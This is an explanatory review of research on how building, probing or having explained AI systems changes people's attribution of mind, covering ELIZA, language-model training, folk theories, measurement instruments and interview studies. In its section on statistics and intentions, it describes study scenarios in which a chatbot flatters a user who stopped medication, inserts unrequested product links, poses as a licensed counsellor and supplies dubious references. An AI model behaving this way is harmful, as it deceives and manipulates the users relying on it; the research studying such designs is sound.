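# How hands-on experience and explanation change what people believe about AI minds

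## Folk theories, mental models and the attribution of mind

People without technical training form their own theories of what algorithms and chatbots are, and many of them credit these systems with some thought, intention or feeling. Researchers in psychology and human-computer interaction (the study of how people use computers) have examined whether these beliefs change when people build or probe a system, are told how it works, or use it through a different interface, though whether any change lasts is a separate question.

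The puzzle goes back to ELIZA, one of the first chatbots, which Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. In *ELIZA*, the paper introducing the program, Weizenbaum (1966) wrote that programs can dazzle even experienced observers, but that once someone explains the inner workings in plain language, the "magic crumbles away". The observer thinks "I could have written that" and comes to see the program as a curio rather than as something intelligent. Weizenbaum hoped that his paper would change how readers saw ELIZA in the same way.

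A year later, in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*, Weizenbaum (1967) told a story that is hard to reconcile with the claim. His secretary had watched him work on the program for a long time and, as he put it, of course knew that she was talking to a machine. One day she asked to try it. After typing a few sentences, she turned to him and asked him to leave the room.

The story is weak evidence because it is a single incident told by the program's author. Watching someone write a program is also different from having it explained, so the secretary may never have had the kind of knowledge that Weizenbaum thought would dispel the illusion. Her request for privacy doesn't show much about what she believed either, since people also want privacy when they write in a diary. Berry and Ciston (2024), who searched the MIT archives for the women in Weizenbaum's accounts, at one point discussed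 whether she was invented or a composite of several users. They later added that they were fairly certain of her name.

By 1976 Weizenbaum had drawn a much stronger conclusion. In a passage from his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* that Berry and Ciston quote, he recalled how deeply people became involved with the program and wrote that very short exposures could induce "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". Later writers gave the name Eliza effect to the tendency to read more understanding into a computer's output than the output warrants. By this definition, the attribution is wrong, which is easy to accept for ELIZA. But whether any current AI system has feelings is in dispute, so a study in which people come to attribute less feeling to one shows that their belief changed, not that the new belief is more accurate.

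### From ELIZA's rules to a language model

ELIZA worked by matching patterns. It scanned the typed sentence from left to right and looked up each word in a dictionary of keywords; the largest Weizenbaum had tried held about 50. If the sentence contained several keywords, the highest-ranked one normally determined the response. For example, in "I know everybody laughed at me", "everybody" outranked "I", because people who talk about everybody usually have someone specific in mind.

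The program then tested the sentence against templates that belonged to the keyword. The template (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words, matched "It seems that you hate me" and split it into four parts: "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule, (WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU), inserted the third part into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you", without using the meaning of "hate". When a sentence held no keyword, the program printed an all-purpose line such as "Please go on" or returned to something the user had typed earlier.

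The best-known set of rules, DOCTOR, imitated a Rogerian psychotherapist, who mostly repeats patients' statements back to them. The choice was shrewd because a patient who mentions a boat ride and hears "Tell me about boats" assumes the therapist has a reason for asking, not that the therapist has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the speaker, who then credits the partner with background knowledge, insight and reasoning.

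Weizenbaum did not think that people would keep this up whatever the program said. An odd reply might even improve the user's image of the partner, because the user invents a clever reason for it. But the image can collapse when these reasons become too numerous or contradict each other. He told first-time users to play a patient and never step out of the role, and he noted how quickly the replies deteriorated when they did. A user who stepped out of the role could find ELIZA's limits without any explanation. Weizenbaum also came to think that the program should reveal its misunderstandings. A second version, which could store facts and calculate, asked the user to confirm a guess (such as whether a ball was a sphere) before continuing. The therapist was only one use of the software, and Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that popular accounts have long undervalued its design.

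A current language model has no such script. Developers start with a very large amount of text, split it into tokens (words or pieces of words), and adjust the model's internal numbers, called weights, so that it gives a higher probability to the token that actually comes next. Lin (2026) explains in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that developers then train the same weights further on examples of instructions with suitable responses and on human judgements about which outputs are better. After that, the weights stay fixed. When a user types a message, the product combines it with the developer's instructions, the conversation so far and perhaps some retrieved documents. The model computes a probability for every possible next token, a selection rule picks one, and the cycle repeats with that token added until the reply is complete. Many products also connect the model to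 tools, so that some of its output starts a search or runs code.

An explanation can achieve less with a language model than with ELIZA. Anyone who knows ELIZA's rules can work out its next reply by hand, but knowing how developers train a language model does not let anyone work out even one of its replies. People are unlikely to think "I could have written that" when nobody wrote the rules. A short explanation can also mislead. Lin counts "just autocomplete" among the popular misconceptions because it correctly describes the first stage of training but ignores what later training and tools add.

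### The terms

"Just autocomplete" is a *folk theory*, an informal, often incomplete belief about how a system works that a person forms without technical training and uses to explain and predict what the system does. Similarly, someone might mention running shoes at dinner, see an advertisement for them the next morning and conclude that their phone is listening. Lin also applies the term to experts' beliefs, arguing that "folk" describes the style of explanation rather than the speaker's education.

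A *mental model* has more structure than a folk theory and lets a person predict what a system would do if the input changed. *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a refrigerator: a person can know what turning the dial will do without knowing any thermodynamics. People often fail to build a mental model of a complex algorithm and fall back on folk theories. A *mechanistic explanation* describes how a system produces its behaviour, such as the statement that a chatbot predicts the next word. It may or may not help anyone predict what the chatbot will write.

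None of these need involve a mind. *Mind attribution* means crediting something with mental capacities such as memory, intention or feeling. *Anthropomorphism* is broader and covers any human trait. An owner who names a robot vacuum cleaner and gives it stick-on eyes is anthropomorphizing it. If the owner also believes that it remembers where the dog sleeps, they are attributing at least one mental capacity to it.

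Researchers often sort mental capacities into two groups. *Agency* is the perceived capacity to plan, decide and act. A driver who thinks the satellite navigation has worked out a clever way round the traffic is crediting it with agency. *Experience* is the perceived capacity to feel, such as to feel pain, pleasure or fear. A child who pats the vacuum cleaner after it hits a table leg, in case it hurt, is crediting it with experience. (Hands-on experience, by contrast, means having built, probed or used a system.) People can credit a machine with one capacity but not the other, which is why many questionnaires have separate questions for each.

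Studies also need separate questions about whether an AI seems conscious and whether people believe it is. A good ventriloquist's dummy seems awake and amused, but no adult in the audience believes it is. Someone can also report that a chatbot seems conscious and deny that it is. An explanation might change the denial, the impression, or neither.

A change in belief shows *transfer* when it extends to a system the person has not studied. For example, a girl might build a simple chatbot at school and afterwards think differently about the smart speaker at home. The change shows *persistence* if a later test, say after a month, finds that she still holds her new view.

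### Four accounts of why people see a mind

Four lines of research give reasons to expect, or to doubt, that people attribute mind to a system differently after building it or having it explained to them. All four predate chatbots based on language models, so much of what they imply about those chatbots is inference.

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, asked why people anthropomorphize at some times and not at others. Part of their answer is that people use their knowledge of human beings as a default, because they have plenty of it and it comes to mind readily when something unfamiliar starts to act. The wish to understand and predict what other things do adds to this tendency, as does the wish for company. People should therefore anthropomorphize more when they have little other knowledge to draw on, badly need to make sense of a thing's behaviour, or are lonely.

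Chatbots remind people of human beings more than most machines do, because they use language. Reinecke, Ting and colleagues (2025), in *The Double-Edged Sword of Anthropomorphism in LLMs*, trace this link to infancy. In one experiment they describe, infants aged 12 to 13 months watched an adult talk with a box covered in brown fur, which beeped in reply. When the box turned left or right, the infants followed its "gaze" as they would a person's, which they do not do with inanimate objects. Capraro (2026), in *LLMorphism*, thinks that adults rely on a similar rule of thumb and treat fluent, responsive language as a sign of a mind. For most of history only human beings produced such language, so the rule was rarely wrong.

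If people fall back on what they know about humans when they don't know how an AI works, a mechanistic explanation should lower attribution of mind by giving them another way to understand the system. Building a system should lower it further, since the builder learns more and has to use that knowledge. Lonely people should change least, because an explanation doesn't relieve their loneliness. Probing a system could even raise attribution, since a person who finds puzzling behaviour feels a stronger need to make sense of it before knowing enough to do so.

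The timing of an explanation may matter too. Reinecke and colleagues describe an experiment in which participants walked through a virtual-reality forest looking for other beings. The researchers had told them the chance of meeting one was either 5% or 95%, but the forest was empty. Participants who expected to meet a being thought they saw one more often, and this expectation had more effect than whether mist obscured the view. The experiment did not involve chatbots, but it suggests that what people hear before their first conversation with one could affect their impression of it more than a later correction would.

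Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, gave belief a much smaller role. They reviewed experiments in which people applied gender stereotypes to computers, identified with computer agents along ethnic lines and returned favours to machines. People were also polite to computers. Aharoni and Fridlund (2007) summarise this finding as showing that people rate a computer tutor more favourably in its presence, and can do so without being aware of it. Nass and Moon called such responses mindless, meaning that people apply social rules out of habit and without reflection. They rejected anthropomorphism as an alternative explanation.

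If the polite user never believed that the tutor had feelings, then correcting the user's beliefs through explanation will not make the user less polite. Building a system should make little difference either, and a programmer who wrote a chatbot's greeting may still feel some pull to return it. Weizenbaum's secretary fits this account well. A study would also fit if a lesson changed people's answers on a questionnaire but they kept thanking the chatbot.

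The account explains less about what people say when asked whether a program has feelings, and it allows that a lesson could change their answers. Its evidence also comes from the computers of the 1990s, whose users had little reason to suspect that the machines had minds. Capraro expects language models to intensify anthropomorphism, and users of these models may believe that they have minds as well as habitually treating them as if they do.

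The philosopher Daniel Dennett argued that people can predict what a thing will do from its physical make-up, from its purpose, or by treating it as an agent that acts sensibly on its beliefs and desires. He called these the physical, design and intentional stances. Knowing an alarm clock's purpose is enough to predict that it will ring at the hour its owner chose. But hardly anyone could trace a chess program's code during a game, so an opponent does better to assume that the program wants to win and will take an undefended queen. Dennett thought people were justified in taking the intentional stance wherever it lets them predict well. Researchers have since built a video experiment on the distinction between the three stances.

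The effect of an explanation should therefore depend on the system. Someone who has learned ELIZA's rules, or built a chatbot from a dozen rules of their own, can predict its replies from those rules and no longer needs to talk of intentions. But being told that a language model predicts the next word hardly helps someone predict what it will write. The best way to guess how it will answer a question about train times is still to assume that it is trying to help.

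Popowski and colleagues have evidence that people can predict a complicated system without having it explained, and that a simple system can still be hard to predict. Their experiment concerned social media feeds and did not ask about minds. Each of their 1,250 participants saw political posts ranked by one of 25 algorithms, with no information about the algorithm, and then guessed which of two new posts it would rank higher. People guessed well when the algorithm followed a single concept that they recognised and applied in much the same way themselves, even when a language model did the ranking. When any of these conditions failed, their guesses were close to random, even for some algorithms that only counted terms.

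Dennett's account applies to agency far more than to experience. Someone playing against a chess program can expect it to defend its queen without supposing that it would feel sad to lose the piece. Similarly, a person might keep describing a chatbot in terms of goals, because this helps predict what it will do, even after they stop believing that it feels anything.

The fourth account comes from research on how people explain illness. The psychologists Cristine Legare and Susan Gelman worked with children and adults in two South African communities where both biomedicine and traditional healing were available. Many participants accepted both biological causes and witchcraft, and adults endorsed witchcraft most. Learning the biology had not replaced the belief in witchcraft. Lin similarly observes that technical and informal accounts of language models can coexist in researchers and policymakers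 as well as in lay users. Popowski and colleagues cite earlier studies in which social media users held several conflicting theories of the same feed and kept using theories that its behaviour contradicted.

If people hold more than one explanation of a chatbot, which one they use depends on the situation. A student who has just had a lesson on next-word prediction will probably draw on it when the teacher asks how a chatbot works. The same student, asking the chatbot for advice late at night, may think of it as someone who understands. The student's attribution of mind could therefore fall in class and return within days, even if they remember the whole lesson, and they might never think of the lesson when using a different system.

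This flexibility makes the account hard to test, because researchers can explain a fall in attribution by assuming that the new explanation was dominant, and the absence of a fall by assuming that the old one was. To test it properly, they would have to look for both explanations in the same person, on more than one occasion and in more than one setting. The other accounts are easier to disprove because each gives a more definite reason why a change would not appear.

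| Account | After building or probing a system | After a mechanistic explanation | Where change should be weakest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of humans is the default | Attribution falls as knowledge grows, but puzzling behaviour may raise it | Attribution falls | In people who want company |
| Social responses are automatic | Social behaviour stays, whatever the builder believes | Stated beliefs may change; social behaviour stays | In behaviour during a conversation |
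| People use whatever predicts best | Talk of intentions drops if the builder can predict the system from its rules | Talk of intentions drops only if the explanation improves prediction | With complex systems such as language models |
| Explanations coexist | A new explanation joins the old one | A new explanation joins the old one and dominates while it is fresh | At later times, in other settings and with other systems |

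## How researchers measure belief in a machine's mind

Whether researchers record what people say about a machine or how they treat it can affect which of the four accounts a study supports. Researchers have not agreed on a method. Galvez and Hanono (2024) searched 501 papers for the most valid and reliable questionnaires about the mental states that people attribute to humanoid robots. They kept 11 papers and noted that the field still had no standard instrument.

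### Ratings of mental capacities

The division between agency and experience comes from *Dimensions of Mind Perception* (Gray, Gray and Wegner, 2007), which analysed 2,399 online surveys. Respondents compared pairs of characters from a set of 13 that included a frog, a baby, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey dealt with one capacity. In the pain survey, for instance, respondents used a five-point scale, with "both equally" in the middle, to rate whether Kismet or a five-month-old called Nicholas was more capable of feeling physical or emotional pain.

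The researchers averaged the answers for each character and used factor analysis, a technique that groups items whose scores rise and fall together. Eleven capacities, including hunger, fear and pain, formed the experience group, which accounted for 88% of the variation. Seven others, including self-control, memory and planning, formed the agency group, which accounted for 8%. Consciousness belonged almost equally to both, so a question about feelings can't replace one about consciousness. Respondents also thought characters with more agency deserved more punishment for causing a death, and said they would find it more painful to harm characters with more experience.

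These scores place Kismet relative to the other characters, so they would stay the same if respondents came to think that every character felt a little less. They also average over many people, each of whom usually judged a single capacity, so they can't show whether one person has changed their mind. The description of Kismet may also have affected the scores, since Gray and colleagues told respondents that the robot "perceives a variety of natural social signals", which already credits it with one mental capacity.

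In the first study of *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life* (Weisman, Dweck and Markman, 2017), each participant saw a photograph of either a robot or a beetle and rated how capable it was of 40 things, such as getting hungry, from 0 ("not at all capable") to 6 ("highly capable"). Because people disagree about robots and beetles, the researchers could see which other capacities participants credited the robot with when they credited it with a given one.

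Weisman and colleagues found three groups of capacities in all four of their studies. The body group included hunger, pain and tiredness; the heart group included guilt, pride and telling right from wrong; and the mind group included remembering, seeing and working toward a goal. But when they repeated the 2007 comparisons with 248 new participants, they found agency and experience again. People seem to use one scheme to tell beings apart and another to sort the capacities of a single being. The groups may also change depending on which being people are judging. When US adults judged infants and children, *Beliefs About the Development of Mental Life* (2025) again found a clear distinction between bodily sensation and cognition, but also separate groups for social connection and negative feelings.

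The choice of scheme matters a good deal for machines, because an average agency score would hide how differently people rate their various capacities. Participants rated robots quite highly for seeing things and sensing temperatures, which are forms of experience, and low for free will and moral judgement, which are forms of agency.

Ratings like these suit studies of change because the same person can give them before and after a lesson. But researchers need to word the items carefully. "Holding beliefs" fell into the heart group, and Weisman and colleagues suspect that participants were thinking of moral or personal convictions. Someone who denies that a chatbot holds beliefs may therefore mean only that it has no such convictions.

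### Questions for children

Researchers ask young children simpler questions. Kim, Yi and Lee (2019), in *Between living and nonliving*, showed videos of a humanoid robot to 120 Korean children aged three to five. They asked "Is it alive or not alive?" and then questions such as whether it needed food and "Can this one think?" It makes sense to score the biological and psychological answers separately, because a child may be sure that a robot doesn't eat and still believe that it can be unhappy.

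The Attribution of Mental States questionnaire is longer, with 25 yes-or-no questions, five each on perception, emotion, desires and intentions, imagination, and knowledge. Each "yes" earns a point, so the total, from 0 to 25, counts the capacities a child attributes to the robot but doesn't measure how sure the child is. In *A Robot Is Not Worth Another*, Manzi, Peretti and colleagues (2020) used it with Italian children aged five, seven and nine, who looked at a picture of one of two humanoid robots, NAO or Robovie. The children also answered the questions about a picture of a human, which averaged 4.6 points out of 5 per category, against 2.7 for the robots. Without the human score, researchers couldn't tell whether a child who said "no" doubted the robot had that capacity or misunderstood the question.

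This check is especially important with the youngest children. When three-year-olds were interviewed for *Preschoolers' anthropomorphizing of robots* (Goldman, Baumann and Poulin-Dubois, 2023), they answered at chance level about robots, animals and ordinary artefacts alike. If children this age gave different answers after a lesson, they might just have guessed differently.

### A choice between two descriptions

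The InStance test measures belief in a robot's mind indirectly, by asking people which of two explanations better fits the robot's behavior. Marchesi, Ghiglino and colleagues (2019), in *Do We Adopt the Intentional Stance Toward Humanoid Robots?*, based it on Dennett's distinction between the design stance and the intentional stance. Each of its 34 items shows three photographs of iCub, a child-sized humanoid robot, above a slider. The sentence at one end explains iCub's behavior by its design, and the sentence at the other explains it by mental states. In an item quoted in Live Science's *Human-like robot tricks people into thinking it has a mind*, iCub picks one of several tools from a table, and the participant decides whether it "grasped the closest object" or "was fascinated by tool use".

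A score of 0 means the participant always moved the slider all the way to the mechanical sentence, and 100 means they always moved it all the way to the intentional one. The 106 Italian speakers in the first study averaged 40.73, but averages for individual items ranged from about 10 to 78. Of the 89 participants unfamiliar with robots, 27 leaned towards the intentional sentences overall.

The score records a preference between two sentences, so it depends on how good each sentence is. Three photographs would hardly convince anyone that even a person was fascinated by tool use. Marchesi and colleagues tried to make a version with a human for comparison, but participants found it very strange because people don't explain human behaviour by the calibration of motors. The test therefore lacks the baseline that the children's questionnaire has.

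Scores also depend on which scenes the researchers include. Spatola, Marchesi and Wykowska (2021), in *The Intentional Stance Test-2*, gave the items to 353 French speakers and cut the test to 12 items. The same robot averaged 50.78 in scenes with a person and 30.62 in scenes where it was alone. Two studies with different mixes of scenes could therefore differ by ten points even if their participants believed the same things. Scores on the short test also correlated with ratings of iCub's agency at only about 0.4, so one measure can't replace the other.

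Datteri (2026) raises a more basic objection, that people can say a robot vacuum cleaner wants to reach the kitchen without assuming, as the intentional stance requires, that it will act rationally.

### Words and behaviour

Researchers can also let people talk and then code what they say. For example, saying that the vacuum cleaner "wants" to reach the kitchen counts as using the language of mind, but saying that "it was programmed to" clean there does not. This method avoids suggesting the idea of a mind to participants. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) combined this method with explicit questions. After a conversation with a chatbot, participants described their impression of it in at least three sentences.

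Software that only counts mental words will make mistakes, because the "want" in "I want a shorter answer" refers to the user's wishes, not the assistant's. Yan, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Who Attributes a Mind to Whom?*, therefore wrote a codebook that records whether the user or the assistant is attributing a mind, and whether they attribute it to themselves or to the other. It also covers messages that a word list would miss, such as "I haven't told anyone this," in which the user treats the assistant as a confidant without using a verb like "feel" or "want" about it. In a check of 30 messages, two trained coders agreed closely about when users attributed a mind to the assistant (0.90 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement), though only six or seven of the messages did so.

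The users were language models, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Haiku 5.5, so the study is useful for its method but can't show how often people attribute a mind to an assistant. Its results also depend heavily on a coding rule that counts phrases asking for the assistant's view, such as "What do you think?", as attributing a mind. A real user may type that because it is the quickest way to get a recommendation. When Yan and colleagues left out these phrases, the two user traits that had raised attribution most, attachment anxiety and extraversion, kept only about half of their effect.

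Behaviour is harder still to interpret. Researchers can look at whether people are polite to a computer tutor, hesitate to switch a machine off, or choose to say goodbye to a chatbot. Someone who hesitates to switch off a robot that begs them not to might think it would suffer, but they might also be enjoying the conversation, worry about breaking expensive equipment, or suspect the experiment is a test of their kindness. Comparing this robot with one that stays silent would show whether the begging affects hesitation, but not which of these reasons explains it.

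### Figurative, expected and very low answers

A "yes" on a questionnaire can mean several things. In *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?*, Peters (2026) distinguishes ten attitudes that might lie behind the statement that a chatbot is conscious. Some users may be playing along, as people do with cartoon characters. Others may treat the chatbot as conscious to be on the safe side, without judging that it is. Others may believe it, and vary in how willing they are to reconsider. Peters's analysis is conceptual, so it doesn't show how common each attitude is, and few existing experiments would help answer that. Datteri observes in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots* (2025) that a large literature covers the mental states people attribute to robots, but few studies set out to ask whether people believe that robots' minds exist.

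Some evidence suggests that people who attribute knowledge to AI systems are not speaking purely figuratively. In one experiment, participants could say that an AI system knew what it was doing or that it merely "knew", in scare quotes, and most chose the version without scare quotes. Stuart and Kneer (2021), in *Guilty Artificial Minds*, interpreted such answers literally and found that participants attributed a guilty mind to artificial agents, groups and individual people to much the same degree.

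The result for groups suggests some caution, however, because people can give a literal answer while attributing very little mind. Hardly anyone who says "The company knew about the leak" thinks that the company feels anything. Participants in one longer experiment even attributed mind to word games, so researchers need to compare any score above zero with the score for something that nobody takes to have a mind. Confidence ratings may also help. Marchesi and colleagues describe earlier work in which people explained a robot's actions by mental causes about as much as they did a human's, but were less confident about the robot.

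A second difficulty is that people may give the answer they think is wanted, which psychologists call a demand effect. Peters suggests that the way the media talk about chatbots could make "yes, it is conscious" seem the expected answer in a survey. A lesson would encourage the opposite answer, because a pupil who has just spent an hour hearing that a chatbot only predicts words can easily guess what the teacher hopes to hear when asked whether it thinks.

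After a lesson on AI, pupils may repeat the teacher's view when asked what they believe. A control group that had a lesson on volcanoes would not solve this, because that lesson gives no hint about the right answer. It would be better to have a stranger ask the questions some weeks later, in a setting unrelated to the lesson. Researchers could also ask pupils to predict what the system will do, as Popowski and colleagues did with social media feeds, because pupils would have to work out the answer themselves.

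Finally, some scores may start too low to fall much. In *Portraying Large Language Models as Machines, Tools, or Companions*, Chen, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 470 US adults, most of whom had first watched a short video, rate language models on 40 capacities from 1 to 7. The averages were 4.68 for mind, 2.63 for heart and 1.66 for body. Even an explanation that convinced every participant that language models have no bodily sensations could lower the body score by only 0.66 points, while the mind score could fall by 3.68. A larger fall for mind would therefore be weak evidence that explanations affect beliefs about thinking more than beliefs about feeling.

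An average near the bottom of the scale can also hide a minority who attribute a great deal of mind to AI. Researchers who study only these people would need a comparison group selected in the same way, because people selected for unusually high first scores tend to score lower the second time, even without a lesson.

### Whether the measures agree

Goldman and colleagues found the clearest disagreement between measures when they gave the same children two tasks. In one, the children chose whether something biological, such as a heart, or something mechanical, such as gears, belonged inside a robot. Five-year-olds gave mechanical insides to both the humanoid Nao and Dash, a round robot on wheels. In the other task, an interview, they mostly denied that Dash had the properties of a living thing but answered at chance level about Nao. Knowing that Nao was a machine inside had not settled for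 them whether it could think or feel. A lesson could therefore teach children what is inside a robot without changing whether they think it has a mind.

Researchers have compared adults' InStance test scores with their bodily responses, with mixed results. In *In natural interaction with embodied robots*, participants' scores were unrelated to how quickly they looked back at the robot's face. However, the study had only 25 participants, and average scores for the two robot characters they met differed by less than three points, leaving little difference for eye movements to reflect. *I Am Looking for Your Mind* reports that pupil widening, a sign of mental effort, did predict individual leanings towards one kind of description. But the researchers measured pupils during the test itself, so the result is not an independent sign of what participants believed about iCub and may instead show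 how hard they found it to choose a sentence.

Indirect measures don't always agree with each other either. *Social Robots to Test Flexibility of Human Social Cognition* describes a brain-imaging study in which areas associated with thinking about other minds responded to human partners but not to a robot or a computer program. But *The robotic mentalist* cites evidence that people's automatic responses to robots and humans may be similar, and that most of the difference appears when people consciously consider whether a robot has a mind. One possible reason for the disagreement is that indirect measures record very different things, from blood flow in the brain to a glance.

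Nearly all of this work concerns robots with faces, and there is less evidence about chatbots. Peters notes that studies of whether people attribute consciousness to AI have relied entirely on what respondents say. If a user sincerely denied that a chatbot was conscious but felt guilty after insulting it, these studies would record only the denial.

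## Interviews: the theories people form about feeds and chatbots

In open-ended interviews, people describe a system in their own words and may bring up explanations that researchers would not have thought to include in a questionnaire. The older interviews concern the algorithms that choose and order posts in social media feeds. Few people wonder whether a feed has feelings, so these interviews are a useful starting point.

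### Feeds

*How People Form Folk Theories of Social Media Feeds* (DeVito, Birnholtz and colleagues, 2018) reports interviews with 28 people aged 19 to 25 in and around a university in the American Midwest. Each participant talked about the platform they posted to most (Facebook, Instagram or Twitter) and explained who they thought saw their posts, and why. The interviewer wrote every factor they mentioned on a card, and participants arranged the cards to show how the platform would treat a post. They then received extra cards with factors such as location and time of posting, and could rework the arrangement.

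About nine in ten participants relied at least partly on what they had noticed on the platform. One exchange student, most of whose friends were in Singapore, saw that Instagram didn't favour posts from friends in the United States and concluded that location had little effect. Another participant saw a button for hiding similar posts and inferred that Facebook must consider a post's content. Neither could inspect the posts their feed had left out, which the FeedVis tool showed to Facebook users.

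Half the participants combined such observations with information from outside sources, mainly the media and friends. One had suspected since high school that likes and comments affected her Facebook feed, because strangers' posts appeared when a friend had commented on them. Much later, her boyfriend, who had got the idea from a Reddit post, told her that Facebook filters the feed by how often people like each other's posts, and she took this as confirmation.

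Theories built this way usually had several parts. One participant thought that Instagram favoured celebrities because they bring in money, and that it also lifted posts by people who had been silent for a while, because "they're like 'oh, this user's finally using this platform'". Here "they" could easily mean the company's staff, so the remark may not be mind attribution, although it sounds like it. People can talk about what a feed is trying to do without believing that the software has aims of its own.

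DeVito and colleagues judged 17 of the 28 theories malleable and eight rigid, and could not classify the other three. One participant, who claimed to understand 10 to 20 percent of how Facebook's feed worked, tripled the number of factors in her arrangement after getting the new cards. Another stated his theory as fact but called it a guess when the interviewer challenged him. The people with rigid theories had mostly relied on their own observations, and one of them rejected every new card. Close familiarity with a system may therefore make a folk theory harder to change, but eight people are too few to be confident of this.

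The figure for malleable theories may also be too high, because it depended partly on what people did with the extra cards. Someone who receives a card from a researcher may find a place for it out of politeness, or because they assume it must be there for a reason. Each interview lasted at most 90 minutes, so nobody knows whether people still held their revised theories a week later.

In a German project published in 2021, researchers interviewed 30 internet users to prepare a survey and identified five theories about algorithms. Four were that algorithms serve companies' economic interests, respond to the user's own activity, favour whatever is popular, and work by sorting things into categories. The fifth, which the researchers called algorithmic thinking, rested on mistaken assumptions about what algorithms can do. The researchers then turned the interviewees' explanations into 19 statements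 and put them to 331 people, chosen to match the German population in age, gender and education.

The survey found the first four theories among this broader group, but not algorithmic thinking. The researchers suggested that algorithmic thinking was missing because it was inaccurate, which isn't very convincing, since many inaccurate theories are popular. Perhaps only a few interviewees held the theory, or the survey statements may have described it badly. The results for the other four also need some caution, because agreeing with a statement is easier than thinking of it, and some respondents may have first met a theory in the questionnaire.

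### Chatbots

Li, Kim and Lou (2026), in *Into the black box*, held focus groups about chatbots such as ChatGPT. They found that people had theories about where a chatbot's knowledge comes from and how it works, what the chatbot is like, and what users can expect from it. For instance, someone might believe that ChatGPT looks up every answer on the internet, that it is impartial because it is a machine, and that it will therefore be better at settling an argument than at comforting a friend. People based their strategies for using chatbots on these theories.

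People formed these theories by drawing conclusions from using chatbots, comparing chatbots to familiar objects, and interpreting terms such as "machine learning". A person who takes "learning" in its everyday sense might think that correcting ChatGPT once will teach it the right answer for good, although the model's weights stay fixed after training. Mechanistic explanations have the same problem, because they rely on words like "train" and "predict" that listeners already associate with training dogs and predicting the weather.

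Interviews are also hard to interpret because people describe chatbots in ordinary words. *Where Information Comes From*, a study by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology, draws on interviews with people in the United States and India. The interviewees had no clear vocabulary for how chatbots process information, so they used words for human activities, such as "thinking". Someone who says that a chatbot is thinking may believe it, or may not know another word for how it produces an answer. An interviewer has to ask a further question to find out which.

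People's assumptions about a chatbot may be easier to see when it does something baffling. Rapp, Di Lodovico and Di Caro (2025), in *How do people react to ChatGPT's unpredictable behavior?*, asked 20 people to use ChatGPT 3.5 until it gave them some nonsensical replies, then interviewed them. Participants who had a background in computer science or already used language models regularly interpreted the nonsense as an error, while novices saw it as something the model had done of its own accord.

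The replies also abruptly changed what people thought ChatGPT was. It had seemed soothing and polite, but now it seemed either an obscure "alien" or a human-like being that might be hostile to humanity. A questionnaire might miss this change in the kind of mind people saw, because a participant who first thought ChatGPT was kind and then thought it was malicious could give the same rating both times for its capacity to have intentions.

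The novices' reaction fits the idea that people draw on their knowledge of human beings when they have no better way to explain puzzling behaviour. Ammari, Chen and colleagues (2025) interpret the finding similarly in *How students (really) use ChatGPT*, saying that users whose understanding of the system allowed for the nonsense carried on, while the others found it uncanny. But the group that saw an error included both people who had studied computing and people who had only used chatbots a lot, so the comparison can't separate the effects of technical knowledge and hands-on experience. A sample of 20 people would be too small to do that anyway.

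The result may also depend on the system. A nonsensical reply from ChatGPT 3.5 was obvious, but when a newer model makes a mistake in fluent, plausible prose, a novice may not notice that anything needs explaining.

### Statistics and intentions at once

Some people use both kinds of explanation. In *The Siren Song of LLMs*, Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 34 regular users of language models, aged 18 to 29, about manipulative chatbot designs. Each participant read 11 short scenes in which a chatbot gave two alternative replies to a user's request. One was neutral, and the other contained a manipulative element, such as unrequested product links or lavish praise for a user who had stopped taking medication. Participants said whether either reply seemed manipulative or deceptive, which they preferred and who was responsible.

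Some participants thought that the system was trying to persuade the user. Others insisted that it was only predicting text. A third group agreed that the model had no inner states, yet described its replies in terms that implied care, desire or disappointment. People in this group may have added a new explanation to an old one without replacing it, but they may equally have found "it wants to please you" quicker to say than the statistical version. Shi and colleagues did not report how many participants belonged to each group.

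The questions may have encouraged talk of intentions, because it is hard to discuss whether a reply is manipulative without considering what someone was trying to achieve. Participants could also name the model itself as the responsible party. Blame varied with the scene. When the chatbot posed as a licensed counsellor, 22 people blamed the company and eight blamed the model. When it supplied dubious academic references, 13 blamed the model and 11 blamed the company. Participants who blamed the model did not always credit it with a mind. One attributed its behaviour to "the LLM's nature to respond to input".

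Viana, Erickson and colleagues (2026), in *If You're Not Doing It, Somebody Else Is*, suggest why people switch between the two ways of talking. Between May and September 2025, they interviewed 36 graduate students, nearly all of whom used language models, most often ChatGPT. In their account, a failure such as an invented fact makes the user aware of a risk. The user takes precautions, finds a justification for carrying on, and repeats the cycle at the next failure. During this cycle, users alternate between treating the model as a tool and as something like a person, depending on which view helps them cope with the problem at hand. Earlier research that Viana and colleagues cite found that people forgive a system's errors more readily when they see it as a social actor that can make mistakes.

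If this is right, some people have a practical motive for describing a chatbot in human terms, and explaining how it works would not remove that motive. But the interviewers may have influenced the language here too, because they asked students to recall moments when the model had made "strange assumptions", which already describes the model as if it had a mind.

### Everyday probing

People usually start investigating a feed or a chatbot because something surprised them. They guess at the reason, try something to test the guess, and keep or revise their theory based on the result. One participant in the 2018 interviews described a good example of this kind of informal experiment.

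The participant, a student who had recently moved from India, posted photographs on Instagram to show friends at home what life in the United States was like, but the photographs got little attention. While looking for information about a soccer tournament, the student noticed that the search results seemed to depend on hashtags. Suspecting that hashtags also determined who saw the photographs, the student began using them strategically, and the posts drew more attention, including from friends at home. The student came to believe that hashtags were the main factor in how Instagram distributed posts.

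This was a weak experiment because the student had no similar photographs without hashtags to compare, so better pictures or new followers might explain the difference. Once the hashtags seemed to work, the student also had no reason to keep testing. Learners in a structured programming lesson can change one rule at a time and watch the result, but someone who wants their friends to see a photograph has little reason to be so careful. DeVito and colleagues call such a theory "good enough" because it helped the student reach the right people, whether or not it was correct.

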